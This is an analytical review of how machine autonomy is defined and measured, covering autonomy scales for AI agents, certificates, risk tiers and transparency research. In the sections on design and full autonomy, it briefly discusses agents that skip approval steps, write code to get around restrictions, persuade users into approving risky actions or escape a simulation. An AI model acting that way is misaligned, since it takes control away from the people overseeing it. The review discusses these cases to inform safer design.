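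Kaber has an even simpler reply, based on the user's score. The user is 17.7 percent autonomous with the original coffee machine and 0.7 percent with the improved one. These scores make sense as a measure of who does the work, but not of who is in charge, because the user decided to have coffee and the formula counts that decision as about a second spent pressing a button.

### Giving oneself the law

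Philosophers have an older and more demanding idea of autonomy. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to the Greek *nomos*, or law. An autonomous being sets the rules for its own actions, while an automaton moves by itself but follows a program that came from outside. A self-driving truck that stops at a red light follows a rule that people wrote for it. A driver who resolves never to drive when tired has made a rule for herself, and others can ask her to justify it and blame her for breaking it.

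Under this definition, only responsible persons are autonomous. Spiegel wrote in 2024 that there was no evidence of an AI that was autonomous in the sense of being responsible, and no machine in use in 2026 is generally recognized as one. Philosophers have therefore criticized engineers for calling cars and weapons autonomous.

Spiegel nevertheless thinks the boundary is fluid, because learning algorithms work quite independently of their programmers and are more autonomous than a coffee machine. This seems to mix the two senses of autonomy. A spam filter that learns which messages to block may often surprise its programmers, but it still does what they built it to do. Learning would blur the philosophers' line only if it led the machine to adopt its own rules and treat them as reasons.

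Kaber uses the philosophers' word "self-governance" without adopting everything they mean by it. A rover that picked its own research questions would be forming its own goals, so he could call it autonomous even if nobody would blame it for a bad choice. His requirement is therefore weaker than theirs, though every existing machine would be classified the same way under both if his is read strictly.

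### Whether the difference is in the machine

Lyons and colleagues argue that because machines are deterministic and follow algorithms, the distinction between automation and autonomy depends on how people perceive the machine. For example, an autopilot and an autonomous drone both compute their next action from their inputs and their programs.

Determinism can't support this conclusion by itself. A clock and a pocket calculator are both deterministic, but the difference between them doesn't depend on who is observing them. Also, not all machines are deterministic in the ordinary sense, since language models usually select each word partly at random.

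The argument is more persuasive as a claim about prediction. Lyons and colleagues say that people don't need to think of a machine as having goals if they can predict exactly what it will do, but may need to when they can't see what determines its actions. They cite an experiment in which people accepted a path planner's rerouting of a drone twice as often once they could see the reason for it. People who trusted the planner more were more likely to comply only when they couldn't see the reason. Beernaert and colleagues make a similar point about household machines. A small child may think a washing machine has a mind of its own, while the engineer who programmed a robot vacuum cleaner finds its movements predictable.

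But being hard to predict isn't enough to make a system autonomous. Nobody would call a thermostat autonomous because a fault makes it turn the heating on at random.

In the same paper, Lyons and colleagues write that the difference between relying on an autopilot and relying on a drone as a wingman is "qualitative and real". They attribute it partly to the degree of autonomy, and partly to people's evolved tendency to cooperate and the distinct brain processes involved. These claims are compatible if the difference in kind is in how people behave. Machines could vary by small degrees while people switch between treating them as tools and treating them as partners. Designers would then have good reason to find out when people switch, even if nothing special changes inside the machine at that point.

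Kaber's best answer is that people can be wrong about whether something is autonomous. If autonomy were only in the eye of the beholder, the car owners who thought they could already buy a self-driving car could hardly have been mistaken. Two of his requirements also don't depend on anyone's impression, because an engineer can count how often a robot breaks down and how often it needs help. His self-governance requirement is harder to defend, because whether a heating schedule is a calculation or a goal may depend on who is describing it.

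### Where a tool becomes a teammate

Researchers who study teams of people and machines can't leave the question open, because they have to decide which experiments to include. O'Neill, in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, says that the field was confusing such teams with ordinary automation and needed "to draw a line in the sand". He and his co-authors drew it on the condensed ten-level scale:

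| Levels | What the computer does | Their label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Manual control |
| 2–4 | Lists, narrows or recommends options | No autonomy |
| 5–6 | Acts if the human approves, or unless the human vetoes | Partial autonomy |
| 7–10 | Acts without asking | High autonomy |

They put the boundary below level 5 because they think people won't see a computer as having agency if it only helps with options when asked. From level 5 up, the computer proposes an action and is ready to carry it out, so people are more likely to see it as a teammate.

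The agent must reach level 5, but it and the people must also depend on each other and share a goal, and the agent must have a distinct role that people recognize. A level 10 computer that ignores everyone meets the first requirement but presumably not the others. The review found 76 qualifying experiments and other empirical studies. Among other things, it reported that more autonomous agents tended to bring better results, and that teams with agents tended to do worse than teams made up only of people.

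The boundary is hard to defend at level 4, where little may change, as the 2022 experiment *Teammates Instead of Tools* shows. Each participant monitored four agents that detected objects on a mission. At level 4, an agent suggested an object's target type and the person decided. At level 5, the agent marked the type and the person confirmed or changed it. The agent offered the same opinion in both conditions, and the main difference was who entered it. *Teammates Instead of Tools* calls the agents teammates throughout, even at level 1, where they only detected objects and did not help identify them.

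The review also relies on Wynne and Lyons's account, in which teammates can typically choose *or recommend* a course of action. A level 4 computer recommends one. It would be odd to say that a surgeon's most trusted colleague isn't on the team because they only give advice.

Kaber would object more to the choice of scale than to the cut-off. O'Neill and his co-authors define an autonomous agent partly by its degree of self-government, but the ten levels don't cover who sets the goal. Kaber could still accept the cut-off as a rule for choosing studies, since reviewers need one, while denying that it defines autonomy.

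O'Neill asks whether the definition is enough to identify agents that people treat as teammates rather than tools. Many of the studies can't settle this because they didn't always make clear whether participants saw the agent as a team member. All of them took place in laboratories, with student teams put together for the purpose. People can also treat a machine as a companion when it has no autonomy. Lyons and colleagues give the example of Paro, a robot baby seal that people respond to socially.

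Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, criticize the review on other grounds. They say that levels of automation neglect the human side and are too coarse to describe complex interactions. They also find "human-autonomy teaming" misleading, because "autonomy" could refer to the person's, the machine's, or the degree of autonomy in their relationship. They prefer "human-AI teaming", which is a better name, but they define it as teamwork with AI systems that act at least partly autonomously, so their definition still relies on the concept of autonomy.

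### A chess program and a warehouse robot

Two machines show how far these definitions disagree. The first is a chess program that plays a full game against a club player. Its programmers gave it the aim of winning and a way to compare positions, but it plays far better than they do, and they can't predict its moves. The second is a warehouse robot that carries shelves wherever a dispatch program sends it. When its battery falls below 20 percent, it puts down its shelf, drives to a charger and later resumes carrying shelves.

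Many people would probably find the chess program cleverer and the robot more autonomous. Luck and d'Inverno's definition can explain this, because the chess program has only the goal its programmers gave it, while the robot, much like their tire-fitting robot, drops an assigned goal for one that arises from its own needs. But a rule about 20 percent is about as simple as a motivation could be, and anyone who thinks "hunger" requires more than a threshold will group the robot with the thermostat again.

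Beernaert and colleagues' formula can give the chess program and the robot almost the same score. Suppose the chess program and its opponent each initiate half of the interactions, and chess has a complexity of 5λ, the top of the practical range. The program's autonomy is then 0.5 × (1 − e^(−5)), or about 50 percent. If the robot initiates 80 percent of its interactions and its task has a complexity of λ, it scores about 51 percent. An analyst could rate the complexity of chess much lower, because computers have beaten world champions since 1997. With a complexity of λ, the chess program's score drops to about 32 percent.

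The chess program is not its opponent's teammate, because they don't share a goal. As a classic argument for teaming with machines, Lyons and colleagues mention that novice chess players working with an intelligent agent can outplay masters. If the agent only suggests moves, it is at level 4 and O'Neill's team threshold would exclude it, even though the same software has high autonomy when it plays alone.

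| Definition | Chess program | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Kaber's three requirements, read strictly | Automated, because others set its goal | Automated, because others set its jobs and its charging rule |
| Self-sufficiency and self-directedness | Autonomous in choosing moves | Autonomous in staying charged, but not in choosing jobs |
| Independence from a particular other | Autonomous from its programmers in choosing moves | Autonomous from the staff in charging, but not from the dispatch program in choosing jobs |
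| Goals that come from motivations | Not autonomous | Autonomous, if a battery threshold counts as a motivation |
| Independence and task complexity | 32 to 50 percent, depending on how complex chess is | About 51 percent |
| Giving oneself the law | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| The eye of the beholder | More autonomous to its opponent than to someone who can trace its calculations | More autonomous to a visitor than to a worker who knows the 20 percent rule |
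| Team threshold at level 5 | High autonomy when it plays alone, none when it only advises | High autonomy in charging, but a teammate only if it shares a goal with workers who see it as one |

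## Levels of autonomy for robots and AI agents

Whether the warehouse robot counts as autonomous depends on the definition, but the company that runs it still has to decide who watches it and how closely. Researchers have built several newer scales to help with such decisions. Most rank how autonomous a robot or AI agent is without settling whether it has goals of its own. Depending on the scale, the ranking is based on the functions the machine performs, the range of tasks it does unaided, or the role it leaves to its user.

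### The functions a robot performs

Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers adapted the older automation scales for robots in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014). They define a robot's autonomy as the extent to which it can sense its surroundings, plan, and act towards a goal without external control. The robot or someone else may set the goal, so their definition doesn't require self-governance in Kaber's strict sense.

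"Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction" assigns each function to the human, the machine or both, as Endsley and Kaber do, and arrives at ten levels. Its functions are sensing, planning and acting. If a nurse plots a delivery robot's route and the robot drives it, the robot is at the batch processing level. If the nurse only names a ward and the robot works out the rest, it is at executive control, four levels higher.

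Two of the levels in between divide the functions identically and differ only in who starts a change of plan, so a list of functions doesn't distinguish them. Under "shared control with human initiative", the person watches the robot and steps in when it has difficulty. Under "shared control with robot initiative", the robot asks for help. A nurse with twelve robots would have to watch them all under human initiative, but could do other work under robot initiative, as long as the robots can detect when they need help.

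### The range of tasks an agent does unaided

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE driving levels to AI agents of any kind. They treat autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The "principal" in their scale is whoever the agent works for:

| Level | What the agent does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
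| A.0 No autonomy | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1 Restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees all the other tasks |
| A.2 Partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 Intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 High | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the agent outside those circumstances |
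| A.5 Full | All tasks | Nothing |

On the SAE driving scale, a level 4 car handles its own fallback, but at A.4 the principal keeps oversight for cases the agent isn't suited to. A company that treats the two levels as equivalent might have nobody on call to oversee those cases.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate three other properties separately, also from 0 to 5. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity is how far the agent can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. Together the four ratings form an agent's profile:

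| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools such as a browser | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same level of autonomy, but a regulator should presumably care much more about Claude, because AlphaGo can affect only a Go board. The profile shows this difference, which a single scale could not.

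The autonomy ratings are less convincing. AlphaGo chooses all its moves without help, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it A.3 because people start and end its games, fix technical problems and check that it follows tournament rules. If the task is playing a game of Go, AlphaGo arguably belongs at A.4. As with the autopilot, the rating depends on what counts as part of the task. The criteria also change from the number of tasks at the lower levels to the circumstances and the amount of oversight at the higher ones. An agent that does one task and never needs human help would fit A.1 by the lower-level criterion and A.5 by the higher-level criteria.

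### The role left to the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the most detailed of the newer scales. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without its user, and ranks autonomy by what the user still does. The user is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. For example, if a chatbot passes a patient's question to a specialized medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

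Each level requires certain controls:

| Level | User's role | How they divide the work | Controls the agent must have | Examples from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | Planning that the user manages; no action unless the user invokes or approves it | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
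| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most tasks, and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to collect detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or an action is risky | Requests for approval of consequential actions; conditions for approval that the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

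The role names can be confusing because Feng and colleagues' scale names the user's role, while an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* describes, names the AI's. The "consultant" is the person in Feng and colleagues' scale, but in the earlier one it is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. Product names can add to the confusion, since OpenAI's Operator is at Feng and colleagues' collaborator level, where the user is no longer the operator.

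To show what changes between levels, Feng and colleagues imagine one research agent built in five ways. Each version has the same model, computer and tools, which let it browse the web, run code, write documents and click through programs. The user also asks each version for the same thing, help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

When the user is the operator, the user does the planning. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarizes a report when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts analyzing data.

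When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan that the user edits directly. The user might give the agent the reading and keep the data analysis. When the agent reaches an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who lets it skip the article. The user can also take over if, for example, the agent invents references or keeps repeating the same search.

When the user is a consultant, the agent also drafts a plan, but the user has to ask for changes instead of making them. The agent checks its references with the user and asks which areas of the literature to explore further. The user can pause the agent and have it redo a step but may have no way to take over.

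When the user is an approver, the agent shows them its plan only to inform them. It asks for passwords when it reaches a login screen and skips other articles it can't open. It chooses the datasets itself. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document with bullet points, and the user accepts or rejects that format.

When the user is an observer, the agent changes its plan as it works, chooses its own questions and data, and produces a finished report with code and figures. If it gets stuck, it keeps trying solutions or finds another approach.

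The user also has fewer ways to correct a mistake at each higher level of autonomy. If the agent copies a figure wrongly into its notes, a collaborator can fix it, and a consultant can ask the agent to fix it. An observer who sees the mistake in the logs can only let it stand or shut down the whole project.

Feng and colleagues don't claim that higher levels are better. They think the operator level suits high-stakes expert work, for which someone may be legally accountable, and people who want to learn a skill. The approver level suits work with many small decisions that do little harm if they are wrong. Its weakness is that bored users may approve things without reading them, much as people ignore alarms that are usually false.

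### Autonomy and agency

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency. They use "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" loosely covers whatever prompts a machine to act. In practice, an agent's agency depends largely on its tools.

In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator runs all day in the background of an application and does many sums without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy.

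The distinction gives a developer two ways to make an agent safer. If a company worries that its agent might delete customer records, it can take away the agent's permission to delete anything, or it can make the agent ask first. Removing the permission works even if the employee who approves requests isn't paying attention, while requiring approval still lets the agent clean up old records.

A list of tools is a crude measure of what an agent can do, though. A calculator agent that checks homework and one that sets the interest on a bank's loans might have identical tools and equally little supervision, but the second agent's mistakes would cost people money. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's concept of efficacy handles this case better because it covers both the agent's surroundings and its abilities within them.

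For some tools, the two levers also affect each other. An agent that can run any code it writes may be able to build the tools its developers left out, or bypass the step where it is supposed to ask. This depends on how its developers enforce their restrictions and how capable the agent is.

### Whether autonomy is a design decision

The second claim is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its operational environment. The five research agents, for example, have the same model, tools and computer but differ in autonomy. A very capable agent can be only an assistant if it has to consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

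According to *Defining AI Agents*, Morris and colleagues tie autonomy more closely to capability, suggesting that agents reach higher levels as their capabilities progress. The two views can be reconciled if capability limits the levels at which an agent is worth using and the developer chooses among those. A research agent that invents half its references would be useless if its user were only an observer, but a better one could work at any of the five levels.

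A harder case for the claim is an agent that exceeds the authority its developers gave it. Suppose the developers make a design decision to have the agent seek approval, but it sometimes acts without asking.

Feng and colleagues define an agent's level of autonomy by how far it is *designed* to work without its user. An agent that ignores its approval step is therefore still at the approver level, much as a car stays at SAE level 3 when its user falls asleep. Because the level records what the developers intended, a user can't rely on it to know whether the agent will actually ask before it sends an email.

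How well an agent's design predicts its behavior depends on the kind of control. Suppose one email agent is told to ask before sending, while another can't send anything until its user clicks a button to release the password. The first agent's level of autonomy depends on whether it follows instructions. The second agent's level holds unless it finds another way to send the message, which a more capable agent is more likely to do. So design seems to be a roughly accurate guide to behavior for weak agents and for controls that the agent can't get around, but less so for strong agents limited only by instructions.

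Some levels also work as designed only if the agent is capable enough. An agent with an approver has to recognize which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues concede may be difficult. An agent that mistakes a payment for a routine click won't ask for approval, even though it is following its instructions. They also raise the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. This would reduce the user's real influence without changing the agent's official level.

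### Measuring autonomy

A developer's statement that an agent is at the approver level is therefore only a claim, and someone has to check it.

One way to assess an agent's autonomy is to read its code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Reading code costs less than testing a running agent and avoids the risk that the agent does damage during the test. Three researchers scored each application low, middle or high on five attributes. Two attributes concern the agent's impact: what actions it can take, and how well the developers have sealed off its environment. The other three concern oversight: whether the developers have fixed or limited the exchanges between agents, whether the agents consult a human, and whether anyone can see what the agents are doing.

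Many of the scores come from specific settings. For example, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only when it is about to finish, or never. Seven of the ten applications scored high because they never consulted the user, and eight scored high on actions, mostly because they could run arbitrary code.

The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.64 overall, but it varied by attribute:

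| Attribute | Agreement |
|---|---|
| How agents' exchanges are arranged | 0.67 |
| Whether they consult a human | 0.65 |
| How closed the environment is | 0.60 |
| Whether people can see what they do | 0.47 |
| What actions they can take | 0.30 |

The raters agreed least about what the agents could do, apparently because developers add their own tools on top of the framework. This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone assessing risk, although ten applications are too few to show how large it would be elsewhere. The raters were also better at scoring autonomy than agency, as Feng and colleagues define those terms.

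The settings also leave out a lot about oversight. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. They think the answer may depend on the kinds of action involved, which a single setting doesn't capture. Code also can't reveal behavior that appears only when the agent is running, such as whether it follows an instruction to ask for approval.

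Observers may have no access to the code at all, for example if they encounter someone else's drone. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, proposes to infer a level from behavior alone:

1. Compile a table of what a human would do in the same situation, such as the turns a driver would make.
2. Record the machine's actions as a sequence, keeping those that appear in the table.
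3. Count the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other.
4. Convert this edit distance into a level from 1 to 5, with a larger distance giving a higher level.

Pittman treats the result as a minimum, since a machine might be capable of more autonomy than it has shown. The proposal is theoretical and untested, and it has the basic problem of measuring how far a machine departs from human behavior rather than how well it acts without human help. A self-driving car that drove exactly like a person would get the lowest level, while a car with a drunk driver might get a higher one. An outside observer also couldn't tell if a remote operator was steering the machine by video.

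Feng and colleagues propose a third method, called assisted evaluation, to find the least user involvement an agent needs to succeed. The agent attempts a set of tasks while a user, who may be a person or another AI, stands by. In the first round the user does nothing. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is at the observer level. If not, the user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, gives advice in the one after, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The user's records of the last round determine the level.

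An agent's level depends on the threshold. Suppose an agent completes 72 percent of its tasks alone, 84 percent with approvals and 93 percent with advice. A threshold of 70 percent puts it at the observer level, 80 percent at the approver level and 90 percent at the consultant level. Easier tasks would also raise its level.

Assisted evaluation also fits poorly with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability, because how much help an agent needs to succeed depends mostly on how capable it is. An agent designed to work without consulting a user is highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition, even if it gets most of its tasks wrong. Assisted evaluation would give that agent a lower level, or no level if it has no way to accept help. For safety, it matters more whether an agent waits for approval when it should, and an evaluator could test this directly by withholding approval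 and seeing whether the agent goes ahead.

The human intervention rate, listed in *Defining AI Agents*, is a simpler measure for agents already in use. It shows how often a supervisor has to step in, for example to approve or undo an action. If a supervisor steps in on 30 of 200 tasks, the rate is 15 percent. But the rate also falls when supervisors stop paying attention, so a low rate doesn't prove that the agent can work without supervision.

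### Certificates and risk tiers

Feng and colleagues' main proposal for using their levels is the autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. A third party, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would issue it. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests before deciding.

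The certificate would apply only to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer gave the agent a tool for changing a database, the certificate would lapse until the issuer had reviewed the new version, though a minor update might need only a quick review. Other developers and agents could read the certificate to find out what to expect from the agent. For example, a system made up only of agents that need an operator would get nothing done, because they would all be waiting for instructions.

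A certificate would limit an agent's autonomy, which is only part of its risk. For example, some companies' safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign, but Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can do so after one click from its user is about as risky as one that needs no click. A user may also want the agent to do harm. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on roughly 30 targets. The agent carried out around 80 to 90 percent of the attack autonomously, and the remaining human involvement was no safeguard because the humans were the attackers.

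The TrustX framework uses Feng and colleagues' levels as one input among several. An organization scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how much authority it has to act, how sensitive its data are, how many people a failure would affect and whether anyone can undo its actions. It also picks the agent's autonomy level. The rules then assign a tier:

| Tier | When it applies | Examples of controls |
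|---|---|---|
| Low | Every dimension scores 1 | Documentation, audit logs |
| Medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5; the consultant and approver levels also lift borderline cases | Limits on behavior, a kill switch, closer monitoring |
| High | Any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at the observer level | Validation by a third party |

Liu and colleagues let a single high score decide the tier so that eleven low scores can't offset it. Under these rules, the average never helps to separate the medium tier from the low one, although they say it does. A single 2 makes the agent medium whatever the average, and if every score is 1, the average is 1.

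A more important drawback is that the framework would put the calculator agent in the high tier, along with an agent that can move a company's money unsupervised. One of the twelve dimensions is autonomy, and an agent with no real-time oversight scores 3 on it, which is enough for the high tier even if the agent scores 1 on everything else. Feng and colleagues separated agency from autonomy partly so that people could treat such agents differently. The framework collects the scores needed to do this, but its final rule discards them.

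The rule also gives organizations little reason to add approvals, because an agent that handles regulated data is in the high tier even if a person approves each of its actions. This may be the right choice for a cautious regulator, but an organization might decide not to pay for a person to approve actions if that doesn't lower its agent's tier.

### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

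Some researchers would go further than tiers and certificates and rule out the top level altogether. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people give up to it.
2. The more control people give up, the greater the risks, including risks to human life.
3. Agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.
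4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would make up for the additional risk.
5. Therefore, nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

To support the second premise, they collected descriptions of agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies, research and the news. They sorted the claimed benefits and risks under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how each changes as autonomy rises. Their argument is about what could go wrong, since they didn't count accidents or compare agents in use.

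Their security argument is probably the most persuasive. As long as developers write all the functions that an agent can call, they can block some kinds of harm in advance, for example by preventing the agent from contacting third parties. If the agent can write and run new code, it may cause breaches that the developers didn't foresee.

Mitchell and colleagues also give the example of a 1980 incident in which computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good reason to keep a person in charge of launching missiles, but a weaker reason to keep one in charge of a literature search, where a false alarm wastes an afternoon.

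The fourth premise fits awkwardly with their analysis, which finds that greater autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient. Feng and colleagues, who cite the paper, give two reasons someone might still build an agent whose user only observes. The material may be so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors the agent would avoid alone, or the agent may work in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its mistakes can't affect the outside world. They accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned with what people want. So the disagreement is mainly about whether to allow exceptions.

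The disagreement is also partly about words. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent confined to a simulation is arguably within such constraints, and if so, they could allow it without giving up their conclusion. But their table of levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, where the system is in control. That would include an ordinary coding agent that waits for a programmer to approve each command, which Feng and colleagues would place at the approver level or below. It would also seem to include most of the AutoGen applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected.

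The narrower definition makes the argument more plausible, but it is harder to tell which agents meet that definition. An agent in a simulation is constrained only while the simulation contains it, and its developers may not learn that they have built a fully autonomous agent until it escapes.

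## What an agent should communicate

A level of autonomy specifies what an agent may do without asking, but not what it has to tell people while it works, so designers have to decide that separately. They can start from whether the agent is automated or autonomous, because people need to know different things about each kind.

### From a kind of agent to a list of messages

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that the way designers divide functions between people and agents determines people's tasks, which in turn determine what people need to know. For example, an infusion pump is an automated agent, and the nurse who uses it sets the flow rate and acts as its fallback, stepping in if something goes wrong. The nurse needs to know whether the pump is running or paused (its mode), how long the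 battery will last (a limit) and whether there is air in the line (a fault). The nurse doesn't need the pump's reasons for delivering 50 milliliters an hour, having chosen that rate.

Suppose a robot in the same hospital plans its own medicine rounds. A nurse on ward 3 sees it roll past towards ward 5. No procedure fixes the order of its stops, so the nurse can't tell whether it has changed its route for a good reason or missed a patient by mistake. It would help the nurse to know the robot's goal, why it is going to ward 5 first and when it will be back.

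Scali and Macredie hold that an autonomous teammate must make its goals, actions, reasoning and expectations known. Lyons and colleagues explain that this matters because people need to know a partner's goals when they can't predict exactly what it will do. Alonso and de la Puente want robots to report when and why they fail and how people can correct the error. It may be enough for an automated agent with a human fallback to communicate its mode, limits and faults, but that is an inference rather than a claim from these papers.

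An autonomous agent should also communicate everything on the automated agent's list, though this too is an inference. The robot can get stuck in an elevator, and someone then has to know. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026) combines the two lists in a similar way. It proposes that a fighter pilot has to understand an autonomous system's mode and limitations, as well as its intended actions and its confidence in them.

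Researchers call this kind of openness transparency. (Engineers who build remote-controlled robots use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for a machine so responsive that the operator hardly notices it is there.) Alonso and de la Puente observe that more autonomous systems tend to be less transparent. The less of a task a person does, the more they depend on the agent's reports to know how it is going.

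### The three levels of agent transparency

The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, sorts an agent's messages into three levels. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set it out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. The levels follow the three parts of Endsley's definition of situation awareness: perception, understanding and projection. For the hospital robot they might look like this:

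| Level | What the agent conveys | What the robot might display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, plans and progress | Taking antibiotics to ward 5; battery at 60 percent |
| 2 | The reasoning behind its behavior, and its limitations | Ward 5 first because its dose is due at 2:00 and ward 3's at 3:00 |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | Ward 3 by 2:15, with a one-in-five chance of a ten-minute elevator delay |

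With only the Level 1 message, the nurse on ward 3 learns that the robot passed by on purpose but can't judge whether that was wise. The Level 2 message lets the nurse catch a mistake, for example if a doctor moved ward 3's dose to 1:30 and nobody told the robot. The Level 3 message helps the nurse decide whether to wait or fetch the medicine.

These levels describe kinds of information and are independent of levels of autonomy. An agent could provide all three kinds or none, however much or little it does.

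The agent can communicate all of this with icons instead of sentences. In one set of experiments, people watched a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. On its display, a battery symbol showed the robot's status, and a number on the map showed the waypoint it was heading for. A clock meant that its priority was saving time, a red box beside the clock meant a predicted loss of time, and a light red border marked uncertain information.

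The boundaries between the levels are not very firm. Lyons and colleagues compare the highest level to telling a teammate what one intends to do, because intentions concern future behavior, but the model puts goals and plans at Level 1. According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, experimenters have also differed over which information belongs to which level. "Level 2" may therefore mean different things in different experiments, which makes their results hard to compare.

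The levels also don't distinguish between informing people and steering them. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) separates descriptive explanations, which inform a person's decision, from prescriptive ones, which guide the person to a choice that someone has already made. The robot could tell the nurse that ward 5's dose is due sooner, which the nurse can check, or it could tell the nurse to wait, an instruction the nurse can only obey or ignore.

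### Seventeen experiments

Chen, Barnes and colleagues summarize simulation experiments that used the SAT model. They report that as agents became more transparent, people consistently performed better and also found the agents more trustworthy. The wider evidence is less consistent.

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and found 1,575 separate papers. Only 17 met their criteria, the oldest from 2014. About half concerned military tasks, and eight used the SAT model. Every experiment compared displays that gave people progressively more information, such as a basic plan, then the plan with reasons, then both with projections and uncertainties.

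The results depended partly on what people had to do:

| The person's task | Studies | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's proposals | 6 | Better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones in three of the four studies that tested this; mixed results for speed | One study, with conflicting measures | No change |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | Mostly better | Better or unchanged | Often lower, but higher in one study |
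| Only watch the agent | 6 | Hardly measured | Some improvement, but no clear pattern | No clear pattern |

The reviewers conclude that transparency is promising for the first two kinds of task and doesn't seem to add workload. This is encouraging because an extra display presumably takes effort to read. Perhaps the display also saves people the effort of working out what the agent is doing.

However, the reviewers based this conclusion on a count of results, because the studies reported their statistics too differently to pool. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, so some studies that found "no change" may have been too small to detect one. In 12 of the studies, the participants were not experts in the work.

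Experimenters also measured awareness differently. Some quizzed people about the situation, and others asked people to rate their own awareness. The study with conflicting measures used both, and transparency improved the quiz scores but not the ratings. The quiz is probably the better measure, since the reviewers suspect the ratings reflect confidence more than awareness.

Giving people more information about what an agent is doing doesn't always help them. In one experiment, people supervised a robot that either reported only what it saw and did ("I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left") or also explained that it was turning to avoid a collision. The explanation didn't improve their awareness or performance, presumably because they could guess why a robot turns away from an obstacle. It raised their workload ratings, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading.

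Skraaning and Jamieson ran the most informative experiments, three studies with licensed nuclear operators. In two, the displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components of the plant. The operators reported less workload, responded faster to upsets and noticed more faults. Their awareness improved when the system indicated both what had failed and why, but not when it indicated only what had failed.

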